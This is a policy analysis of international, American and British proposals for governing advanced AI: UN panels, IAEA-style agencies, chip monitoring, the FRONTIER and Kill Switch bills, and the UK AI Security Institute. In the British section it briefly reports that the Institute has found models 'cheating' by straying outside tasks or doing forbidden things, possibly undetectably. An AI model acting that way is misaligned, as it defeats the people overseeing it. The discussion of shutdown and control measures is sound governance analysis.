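The complaint about breadth is harder to answer, because the UN panel's 40 members also have to cover schools, jobs, languages and farming, and can give the most advanced systems only part of their time. The EU panel has a narrower job and more members with relevant skills, such as testing models for dangerous capabilities. The UN panel could reduce the problem by creating a permanent subgroup on loss of control, which would not need a new resolution if the members organised it themselves.

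Other critics have objected to the way the panel writes about AI in general. Salvaggio (2026) argues in *How the UN’s Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* that the report obscures the part people play, but praises a passage that attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. This matters for accountability because a forum can question a company about its decisions, but has no one to question when harm is attributed to a trend.

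### A commission with executives as members

The UN's telecommunications agency convened the AI for Good Global Commission, which was due to hold its first meeting in Geneva on 8 July, the day after the dialogue ended. Its co-chairs are Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, and Paul Kagame, president of Rwanda. The news site Common Dreams, drawing on a report by Axios, lists members including the chief executives of Amazon and Nvidia, the president of Microsoft, a co-founder of Anthropic, Estonia's president and officials from several other countries.

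According to Benioff, the commission has this membership to bring together "the people who build AI, deploy it, shape policy, and represent communities". The AI for Good Global Commission's *About the Commission* says the group aims to strengthen public trust, extend access to AI and speed up its use on global problems. Members will meet once a year and issue calls to action accompanied by practical projects. Their model is the Broadband Commission, which has promoted internet access for more than 15 years by tracking progress and attracting investment.

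Including executives makes sense for building infrastructure or improving disaster response, because they can commit money, chips and staff. The commission's work on trust includes examining how much intervention is needed to ensure that companies develop AI responsibly. Including executives makes less sense there, because the heads of AI companies would be advising on rules for themselves. The EU panel's independence rule would exclude all of them while they held their jobs.

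The commission does not claim to supervise anyone, and it says its work complements that of the UN's scientific panel. But because both bodies have UN backing, a minister could mistake a call to action from the companies for independent advice. An AGI commission could learn what executives know without making them members. The EU panel, for example, can hold hearings with outside interests if three of its members ask, and the secretariat must publish who took part and what the panel concluded.

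## Proposals for an international AGI agency

No international body has technical staff who can examine an AI laboratory's work, as Accascina observed in *UN Approaching AI From Wrong Side* (2026). Britain and the United States test some frontier models under voluntary agreements with the developers, and Accascina asks why the other 191 UN member states should go without that assurance. Since 2023, academics, companies and political leaders have proposed an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites around the world. In some proposals the agency would certify governments, and in others it would inspect companies directly. Every version requires finding something about AI that an outsider can measure.

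### The former presidents' panel

In 2024 the Council of Presidents of the UN General Assembly, a group of former Assembly presidents, called for a panel on AGI because earlier international work had concentrated on narrower AI. Jerome Glenn, who runs a futures research group called the Millennium Project, chaired the nine-member panel, which included Bengio, Lan Xue of China and the computer scientist Stuart Russell. The panel's report came out in May 2025, according to The Millennium Project's *High-Level AGI Expert Panel makes recommendations for the United Nations* (2025).

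The panel wanted the General Assembly to hold a session on AGI and consider four steps, which *Governance of the transition to AGI* (dw2, 2025) sets out.

- A Global AGI Observatory would track research and give governments early warnings.
- An international system would identify best practices and certify AGI as secure and trustworthy.
- A framework convention, a treaty that sets shared aims and leaves room for later detail, would sort AGI work into tiers of risk. Some tiers might need only common standards or licences, while higher-risk work might take place in joint research facilities. The convention would also set red lines.
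- A study would examine whether a UN agency for AGI was feasible, perhaps one like the IAEA.

The panel recommended only a study of the agency, noting that AGI would be far more complex to govern than nuclear energy.

Certification is probably the hardest of the four. It would include verifying that an AGI was under control, did not deceive people and was aligned with human values. But the panel wrote that leading developers had "no viable proposal so far" for preventing the gravest risks with high confidence. A certifier cannot confirm that a system is safe if its developers cannot show that it is. The certifier could honestly vouch only for narrower matters, such as how well a company guards its model's weights. The observatory could start sooner, because much of its work would be collecting and interpreting existing evidence.

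A year later, Glenn's slides for the Council, *Artificial General Intelligence* (2026), still listed the special session and a resolution on the feasibility study as matters for discussion. Glenn also suggested that the Inter-Parliamentary Union, an association of national parliaments, could draft a model law for licensing AGI, which countries could adopt without waiting for the UN.

### What the Millennium Project's participants wanted

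Several of these ideas had appeared in a survey that Glenn's organisation ran before the panel existed. It was a Delphi study, where participants read one another's answers and can revise their own. The organisers first put 22 questions to 55 AGI experts, then used the answers to write a questionnaire for a wider group that included lawyers, diplomats and ethicists. In late 2023, 338 people from 65 countries signed in and 229 answered at least one question, according to The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024).

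The questions assumed a UN agency that would certify each country's system for licensing non-military AGI. Participants rated possible features of the design out of 10.

| Feature | Share giving it 9 or 10 |
|---|---|
| People and automatic systems can switch off an AGI that breaks its operating rules | 70% |
| Compliance with a UN convention on AGI | 57% |
| Agility to anticipate and adapt to changes in AGI | 56% |
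| A clear distinction between AGI and narrower AI | 49% |
| National licensing procedures | 39% |
| Continuous monitoring by an independent system like the climate panel | 38% |
| Software inside every AGI that audits it in real time | 29% |

Support was weakest for built-in auditing, the feature closest to constant inspection. One commenter objected that it would do little about developers who ignored the treaty. The off switch was popular, but some warned that an attacker could trigger it or that a sudden shutdown could do damage.

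Participants agreed less about the institution itself. The most popular of five models was a body of governments, companies and others assisted by narrow AI systems, which 51 per cent rated highly for effectiveness. A UN AGI agency that shared its work with existing international bodies got 47 per cent, and letting AGI emerge from many developers, with no single owner, got 45 per cent. Putting the most powerful chips in a few internationally supervised centres got 42 per cent. The Millennium Project recruited participants through its own network, so a gap of a few points is not evidence of what experts in general prefer.

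### How nuclear safeguards work

The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes peaceful uses of nuclear energy and runs checks, called safeguards, to verify that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons.

1. A country declares its nuclear material and gives the agency design information about the facilities that handle it.
2. Each facility keeps accounts of the material that enters, leaves and remains on site, and the country reports them to the agency.
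3. Inspectors visit to compare the declarations with what is there. They take samples, seal containers and install cameras. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026).
4. The agency reports to its Board of Governors, which represents member countries. The Board can refer a country that breaks the rules to the UN Security Council.
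5. The Council can impose sanctions, but any of its five permanent members can veto them.

The IAEA therefore finds violations but relies on governments to punish them. Countries can also withdraw from the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which obliges most of them to accept safeguards, on 90 days' notice. North Korea did so in 2003.

Inspectors can also lose track of material quickly. Iran declared an enrichment plant at Isfahan on 12 June 2025, and inspectors were due there the next day, but military attacks prevented the visit. The IAEA estimated that Iran then held 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. The agency has since been unable to establish how much remains or where it is, according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026), which adds that this is not evidence of diversion. In September 2026 the agency's head, Rafael Grossi, said it had withdrawn its inspectors and done no fieldwork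 in Iran for more than six months, apart from one inspection at the Bushehr power plant (Dünya's *UAEA'dan İran uyarısı*). An AGI agency would depend just as heavily on continued access.

### Belfield's four institutions

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2024), by the Cambridge researcher Haydn Belfield, describes in some detail four institutions for governing AI that would reinforce one another.

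- National regulators would require a risk assessment, and perhaps eventually permission, before any training run above a threshold of computing power, set at about 10^26 calculations when Belfield wrote. They would also audit data centres and could block the release of models that failed safety tests.
- An International AI Agency would develop common standards, monitor compliance and, like the IAEA, help countries share the benefits.
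- Under a Secure Chips Agreement, members would refuse to export large quantities of the most advanced AI chips to countries that the agency had not found compliant. The NPT restricts nuclear exports in a similar way.
- A partnership of the United States, its allies and private companies would carry out the largest training runs in secure facilities.

Countries would join mainly to keep their access to chips. New generations appear so often that a country could not rely on a stockpile for long.

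Much of the monitoring could happen remotely. The agency could send a coded challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that did not answer in time might be busy with an undeclared training run. The delay would also help show whether a chip was where its owner claimed. Inspectors could visit the largest clusters to check that nobody had tampered with the chips' monitoring features. They would not need to see a developer's code, which should make companies less afraid of losing trade secrets.

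Belfield expects such an agency to consist of the United States and its allies, without China, because of the rivalry between the two powers, Chinese objections to export controls and fears of espionage. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 leading AI supercomputers and China has 15 per cent, according to iTnews' *UN chief warns AI outpacing oversight*. An allied agency could therefore monitor most of that capacity. But American developers would object to any limit that their Chinese rivals did not share, and the American government might well agree.

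Time is another difficulty. The IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and it did not have its model agreement on inspections until the early 1970s. Belfield accepts that the AI institutions could take years or decades to build, and AGI may arrive before then.

### Certifying countries or inspecting clusters

Belfield's agency would monitor particular companies and computing clusters, much as the IAEA monitors particular nuclear plants. Robert Trager and colleagues had earlier proposed a body that would certify jurisdictions instead. It is modeled partly on the International Civil Aviation Organization, which sets standards for governments to apply to their own airlines. The UN agency in the Millennium Project's survey would also work mainly through governments, by certifying their licensing procedures.

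If a company trained a model in a secret data centre, a certifier would check whether the national regulator had the powers and staff to find such a site, and might approve a competent regulator that had missed this one. An inspector who traced the company's chips would be more likely to find the data centre.

Certification is easier for governments to accept than inspection. Soviet objections to on-site inspections held up arms control during the Cold War, and in the 1990s American drug companies lobbied against inspections for biological weapons because they feared losing trade secrets. However, a government that certifies its own AI companies may be lenient with a national champion. Belfield sees the choice as a spectrum, and a combination seems best. The agency could certify national regulators and also have the right to inspect the largest clusters itself. Belfield estimates that only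 five to ten companies would need close attention.

### What an inspector could count

The main objection to modelling an AGI agency on the International Atomic Energy Agency is that nuclear inspectors measure physical things. They can count centrifuges, detect traces of uranium and measure its enrichment. Rost argues that AI capability has no equivalent. Tests can show that a model has a dangerous ability but cannot prove that it lacks one. An evaluator may also have to understand a system more capable than any person, a problem nuclear inspectors do not face.

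Software is also easy to copy. An inventory can reveal that uranium has been stolen, but not that a model's weights have been copied, because the original stays in place. Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, thinks an AI agency like the IAEA is unlikely because the technology's spread is hard to control, according to Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026).

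Belfield replies that training a model requires physical equipment, even though the finished model may be intangible. By 2030, if past trends continue, the largest training run could need tens of millions of advanced chips and 5 gigawatts of electricity, about as much as a city of a million people. Many steps in making the chips depend on a single company. A register could start with reports from six firms and would exclude nearly all ordinary computing, since these chips make up fewer than one in 400,000 chips.

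This is a good answer for the largest projects, but better algorithms would gradually make any limit on computing power less effective. If the computation needed for a given ability halved every year, after four years a developer could match a model trained with 10^26 calculations using only about 6 × 10^24. Each time the agency lowered the threshold to compensate, it would have to monitor more companies. Belfield concedes that large improvements in algorithms, or in methods for spreading a training run over many sites, would weaken the case for all four institutions.

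Downloadable models are a more serious problem because once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can run and modify it without repeating the expensive training. Hatz (2025) notes in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* that even leading advocates of chip controls admit that this has no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine their approach.

Counting chips could help enforce a limit on the biggest training runs, where the most capable systems are likely to appear first. But it could not show that a model was safe or stop copies from spreading, so the agency would also need rules on security and release.

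### Two assessments of the nuclear model

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most analyses of the IAEA as a model stressed its limitations, and many authors thought it inappropriate to copy any single institution. Several preferred to combine functions from different bodies. Hatz still finds the comparison useful, partly because past failures show what to avoid.

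The Baruch Plan of 1946 was an American proposal for an international body to control dangerous nuclear activities. The Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only later, when both superpowers were vulnerable to attack and wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb. Belfield's plan could provoke the same suspicion, because American allies would control the supply of chips while an American-led partnership trained the most powerful models.

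Rost judged the IAEA on six criteria. Rost rated it "strong" for accountability and for dividing work between international and national authorities, and "adequate" for legitimacy and resilience. The agency was rated "strained" for its capacity to correct violations and for protecting countries from domination, since the Security Council's permanent members keep weapons that they deny to others. The accountability rating looks generous after the loss of access in Iran, but it does not affect Rost's warning that, without a substitute for physical verification, an AI agency would have the IAEA's structure but not the knowledge that makes the IAEA's findings credible.

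### Where governments stand in late 2026

Governments are still at an early stage, and their July dialogue in Geneva was not meant to produce a treaty. In September, a candidate to succeed António Guterres as UN secretary-general called for AI to be regulated like nuclear weapons (Digital Journal, *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons*, 2026). On 23 November, at a summit in Barbados, Guterres urged governments to agree by the following year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (The Brussels Times, *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks*).

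Guterres suggested starting with shared safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight. He also wanted countries to use common terms, make their assessments comparable and share lessons from serious incidents, without assuming that one approach would suit every country, according to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026). An inspectorate would need these measures, but they would not give anyone the right to enter a data centre.

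President Emmanuel Macron of France proposed a stronger incentive, arguing at the summit that companies should have to accept the principles of the Paris Call for AI Security to gain access to markets. He said 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call (dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*). Such a requirement would give some influence to countries that have many customers but make no advanced chips.

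Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue the framework. Britain plans to seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI during its 2027 presidency of the G20. Head Topics' *UN chief Guterres calls for global AI risk management framework* called international regulation "little more than a pipe dream" while the United States and China compete for the lead.

Other countries have a growing reason to want an agency anyway. Export controls took Anthropic's most capable model offline in June 2026, and when the US government relaxed them, it let only about a hundred institutions use the model, all American. Accascina warns that the longer one government and the companies it hosts make such decisions, the harder it will be to build an international alternative.

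## American bodies and bills of 2026

Many of the leading AI developers are American, but in early December 2026 no federal statute governed how they trained or released their most capable models. President Trump's administration relied on a voluntary accord and a temporary task force. The main bill in Congress, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would license outside organisations to assess the largest developers and let the Secretary of Commerce stop work on a model in an emergency. Other plans came from a Democratic congressman, Anthropic and several states.

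### The White House Accord

In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order asking developers to submit advanced models for federal review up to 30 days before giving them to "trusted partners", as Lau, Frame and Lennett reported in *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026). The same month, the administration imposed export controls on Anthropic and asked OpenAI to limit access to a new family of models. Developers therefore had few formal duties but could face sudden intervention. The government kept its review framework confidential, so outsiders could not judge the review. In September, the *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish the framework.

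On 29 September, Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of control.

1. Technical controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, and prevent it from entering other systems in unintended ways.
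2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

The accord created no legal duties, though Trump called it morally binding. It also didn't appoint a common auditor or choose a test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

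At first the accord had no deadlines. On 3 December the companies agreed to form their internal teams, hire auditors and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December. They also committed to having minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to hold a board committee meeting by then, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). Stan pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026) that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

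The accord's main advantage is speed, since the companies could have auditors in place three months after signing. But each company picks its own auditor and sets its own minimum standards, and a committee of its own board judges its conduct. A company could therefore meet every deadline and still learn little about whether its models were safe.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Five days after the signing, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026)). Its vice-chairs are Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office; and Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission. The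 vice-president and the defence secretary are also members, and the outside participants include the venture capitalist David Sacks, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*.

The Force has 120 days, until about the start of February 2027, to report on the risks and opportunities of AI. Under its charter, industry is the main manager of risk, and the Force is to recommend measures that agencies could carry out under existing law. The Force has no statutory powers. Trump could extend its work, hand its functions to an agency or let it end.

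Clayton has rejected a pause in development and argued that existing consumer protection and product liability laws can deal with harm from AI. He wants to promote the technology and its safety together, as he says the government did with aviation (Asianet Newsable's *Trump Names Jay Clayton AI Czar, Head Of 'Super Intelligence Force'*). The Atomic Energy Commission had the same two aims, and Congress eventually split it up. The conflict between promotion and safety matters less while the Force only coordinates, but would matter a great deal if it became the basis for a regulator.

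### An industry regulator modelled on FINRA

In July Demis Hassabis, who then ran Google DeepMind, proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), through which American brokerage firms regulate themselves. AI companies would fund it, and its board would include independent experts and people from the open-model community. The most advanced developers would have to submit new models for a safety review before selling them, and the body could also start a coordinated slowdown. Le360's *OpenAI, Anthropic et Google travaillent à un régulateur de l’IA* (2026) reported in September that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were working on the idea.

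Such a body would have the money to hire engineers who understand the newest models, and it could change its rules faster than Congress, but it would also run an obvious risk of capture. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, objected that a small group of AI companies should not set the rules for everyone. In *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, Steele (2026) argued from the record of financial regulation that self-regulatory bodies can play a narrow role but cannot replace public oversight.

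FINRA is less private than the comparison may suggest, because federal law authorised it and the Securities and Exchange Commission must approve its rules. An AI version would also need a statute, partly because rivals that agreed to hold back products could break competition law. The industry's proposal therefore depends on Congress, as the bills do.

Some people who distrust industry control also distrust a federal agency. In *Trump just explained why an AI agency cannot work. He is right*, Gadinis (2026) prefers independent standards and audits to a regulator that the White House controls. The *Slaughter* ruling strengthens that worry because a president can now probably dismiss the heads of most regulators.

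### What the FRONTIER Act would require

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July. The bill, which does not use the term AGI, covers models trained with more than 10^26 calculations and sorts their developers by size, based on revenue and spending over the previous three years.

| Tier | Test | Main duties |
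|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a covered model | Publish a report on each new model it deploys; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Also register, publish and follow a safety framework, commission a yearly audit, and report regularly on risks from internal use |
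| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Also submit to continuing assessment by a licensed verifier |

A company must pass both financial tests to move up a tier. A start-up that raised $20 billion to build AGI but sold almost nothing would stay in the lowest tier, which requires neither a safety framework nor a verifier. This seems a serious gap, because such a company could keep its most dangerous work entirely in-house.

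The bill would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security to write the detailed rules and license the verifiers, which it calls independent verification organisations. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticises the bill for doing little to set up the office. The bill establishes the post in a single line of its definitions, with no budget, term or required qualifications. The Secretary of Commerce would appoint the Under Secretary, so the Senate would have no vote.

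The same critique notes that the Under Secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. As algorithms improved, dangerous models could therefore fall outside the law until Congress amended it.

Verifiers would judge whether a developer had reached "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with certain weapons, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. Precautions are acceptable if they ensure that the model's expected benefits outweigh this risk. This test is reasonable for most products, but a developer that expected AGI to cure diseases and multiply economic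 output could use it to justify a large chance of disaster.

### Who would check the verifiers

A verifier would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry, disclose its funding, and check its staff and leaders for conflicts of interest. It would lose its licence if it stopped being independent, and could lose it if a model it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had failed to fix it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, would report every year on how many verifiers existed, whether they could meet demand, and how independent they were.

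Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that developed this model of verification, expects competition to improve verifiers' methods and the threat of losing a licence to keep verifiers honest. The policy newsletter Policy Gradients argues that the bill uses specialists' greater capacity and leaves the Commerce Department to set standards.

However, each developer would choose its own verifier. If several were licensed, developers could choose the least demanding, and a verifier with few possible clients would have reason to be lenient. The bill also gives verifiers immunity from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. That may be necessary to persuade anyone to do the work, but it leaves the licence as the main check on verifiers. A simple improvement would be for the Under Secretary to assign verifiers and pay them from a levy on developers.

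The Under Secretary would also have to decide whether groups such as METR and Apollo Research count as independent. A strict standard might leave too few qualified verifiers.

### If a developer is judged inadequate

If a verifier concluded that a very large developer does too little to stop its models from escaping control, the ordinary procedure would run as follows.

1. The verifier sends its report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, listing the weaknesses and the changes it recommends. It must report at least every six months.
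2. The developer has 14 days to tell the verifier what it has done or plans to do.
3. The verifier has seven days to give a signed opinion on whether that is enough.
4. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must send the Under Secretary a summary of the findings with the verifier's opinion. It must also publish a redacted copy of the report.
5. The Under Secretary can order a further assessment at any time, including to check whether the developer has made the changes.

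A developer that missed a deadline, hid information from the verifier or misrepresented its response could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million a day, and a court could order it to comply.

This is a strong duty to respond, with a much shorter deadline than the British climate law sets. But the bill contains no express duty to make the recommended changes. A developer could apparently comply by publishing the criticism and replying on time that it intended to do nothing. The Under Secretary must write rules on the "circumstances mandating corrective action", which might require changes, but that instruction appears among the rules for licensing verifiers and may not bind developers. The developer would face greater legal risk if the weakness also breached its own safety framework, which the bill would require it to follow.

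Fathom supports the bill but wants the government to have more ways to make companies close such gaps early, because otherwise the next step is an emergency order.

### Emergency orders and the route of appeal

If the verifier decides that the weakness poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

1. The Secretary can issue a provisional order suspending or restricting the model's development, release or internal use. The developer first gets notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
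2. The developer has ten days to request a hearing. The Secretary then has 30 days to hold it and decide, and must show that adequate evidence supports the order.
3. The provisional order lapses after 45 days at most. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with written findings, which lasts 90 days and is renewable.
4. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, and then in the court of appeals. The order stays in force unless a court suspends it.

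Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. Orders would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs.

The timetable is tight for the government. If the developer and the Secretary both used all the time allowed, the Secretary would have five days left to issue a final order. It is also hard on developers, because courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds until a final order was issued. A company could lose up to 45 days' work to a mistaken order that then lapsed, without a judge ever considering the evidence.

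Policy Gradients approves of letting the government intervene only when a catastrophic risk is imminent, while Fathom worries that by then a catastrophe would be close. The bill's wording may be looser than either side assumes, because it defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" catastrophic *risk*. On a literal reading, a model that already posed a material risk would qualify even if any disaster was months away. But a cautious Secretary, or one who feared losing in court, could easily read it more narrowly. Congress should specify which reading it intends, and the literal one is better suited to irreversible harm.

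The bill requires the verifier to refer the danger to the Secretary, but the Secretary would not have to respond. Congress would receive notice only if the Secretary issued an order. Developers would not have to publish a verifier's urgent supplementary reports, although state attorneys general could request them. As with the EU's qualified alerts, the public might never learn that the government had dismissed a warning.

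Another clause would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This would protect developers from improvised measures like those in June, but if the Secretary refused to act, no other agency could restrict a model for that reason.

### State laws and pre-emption

State legislatures have moved faster than Congress. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It requires developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers, a trade news site. Illinois passed a similar law, SB 315, which also takes effect at the start of 2027. Illinois was the first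 state to require annual independent audits of large developers, beginning in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster.

As introduced, the FRONTIER Act would bar states from placing new obligations on developers for transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits or incident reporting. Trahan's office has said that the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", as Saxena reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). States could still regulate how people use AI, and their attorneys general could help enforce the federal rules.

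Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association, wants one national standard because, he argues, conflicting state rules are costly, especially for small businesses. His association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the association's own assumptions. The point about small businesses is also weak here, because hardly any of them train models with 10^26 calculations.

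Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, accepts a federal role in catastrophic risk but opposes broad pre-emption. He objected to a proposed three-year limit on state laws, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026). An earlier draft from Obernolte and Trahan contained such a limit, but the pre-emption in the July bill has no expiry date.

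On paper, the federal duties are at least as demanding as the states' in several respects, including the 72-hour deadline and the six-monthly assessments. The greater problem is that, for a time, states might be unable to enforce their laws while much of the federal replacement had yet to begin. The bill sets no delay for pre-emption but gives developers a year to publish their frameworks. They would not have to hire a verifier until a year after the first suitable one received its licence, and the licensing rules could themselves take 180 days.

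On 19 November Trahan released an outline of a revised bill that would make the federal rules a floor, leaving more protective state laws in force. She had not published the full text by the end of the month. A floor would remove most of the danger in passing a weak federal law, though companies would still have to follow different rules in different states.

### The Kill Switch Act and Anthropic's plans

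Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on the same day as the FRONTIER Act. Their bill, H.R. 9917, would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after a reported incident. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

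The bill covers only systems that cost more than $100 million to train and that the operator offers to others, and only if the operator earned at least $500 million from them the year before. It also excludes incidents during structured testing. The breach of Hugging Face, which OpenAI disclosed two days before Lieu and Moran introduced the bill, began in a test of an unreleased model and so would probably not have been covered. If Congress passed both bills unchanged, the FRONTIER Act's exclusivity clause could prevent Homeland Security from using its new power against an imminent catastrophe.

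Anthropic's draft bill leaked in October. It would not have required evaluators to hold a licence, and the government could have blocked a model only after showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, according to The Next Web. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which would let the Secretary act first and defend the order afterwards. Going to court first gives better protection against a president who wants to punish a particular company, but it delays action when speed may matter most. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, but Anthropic admitted that the wording of this provision was not precise enough and promised to rewrite it.

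Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went further in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He proposed mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside laboratories and a government power to block risky training. A developer would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one, giving evaluators time to find problems before they carried over into the next model. This is the only one of these American plans with a delay aimed at AI that speeds up its own development.

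Axios reported that Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". The suspicion is reasonable, because leading companies can afford to comply with rules that would burden smaller rivals. But a delay before using the strongest models would mainly burden the companies that have them. The charge is stronger against the plan's details, such as who appoints the evaluators and whether the thresholds spare the companies that proposed them.

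### Prospects in Congress

In early December the FRONTIER Act was still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the House Science Committee, and the Kill Switch Act was still with the House Homeland Security Committee. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing in November and a floor vote in December. On 24 November the Russian newspaper Vedomosti reported that House Republicans still hoped to pass their AI legislation before the new Congress met on 3 January 2027. Lieu also wanted his bill passed by then. Bills not passed by that date lapse, and their sponsors have to reintroduce them.

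*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will control both chambers, with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Lieu, who joins the House leadership in January, is drafting a bill on testing, audits and disclosure that would let states set stricter rules. Hakeem Jeffries, the likely speaker, has not ruled out a select panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions.

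## British proposals of 2026 for an AI regulator

A public body tests frontier AI models in Britain but cannot compel developers to act. In autumn 2026, ten years after MPs first recommended a standing commission on AI, two parliamentary committees called for a regulator with legal powers. The business committee proposed dividing the work between ministers, the existing testing body and the new regulator. The human rights committee recommended creating a single oversight body and prohibiting the development of AGI. By early December ministers had committed to neither plan and were seeking an international agreement first.

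### The AI Security Institute

The AI Security Institute (AISI) is part of the government and has no statute of its own. Ministers set it up in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute and renamed it in 2025 without needing a vote. The human rights committee noticed a matching shift in government policy, from safety to narrower security concerns, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*.

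AISI is well funded for a body of its type. Its American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of AISI's budget, according to *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (Associated Press, 2026). This implies that AISI gets about $80 million a year, more than ten times the Climate Change Committee's average annual spending in its first decade.

The institute's staff test frontier models and study how they misbehave, including what AISI calls cheating, in which a model strays outside its task or does something the rules explicitly forbid. According to Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026), the results suggest that more capable models could cheat in ways that are harder to detect and more damaging, especially in cybersecurity.

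AISI also advises the prime minister, Andy Burnham. In a letter released on 30 November 2026, it described itself as "highly uncertain" about the pace of progress but warned that, on the current path, AI's capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them (IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*). AISI published the letter at Burnham's request, but a prime minister who disliked the advice might not have made that request.

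AISI has no right to see a model before or after its release. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) finds that, while cooperation is voluntary, AISI cannot be sure of seeing a new model before its release or of hearing about incidents. Nor can it count on a company to act when the two disagree about safety. The last gap could matter most, because a developer could release a model even if AISI judged it too dangerous.

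### Ten gaps in British safeguards

The business committee has 11 members from three parties, seven of them from the governing Labour Party. It opened its inquiry on 13 October by questioning former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who had left over safety concerns. It then put their evidence to representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind, before hearing from AISI and government officials, according to its announcement, *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). The committee published its report on 18 November. It was able to work this quickly partly because it had already taken evidence on AI for an inquiry into the future of work.

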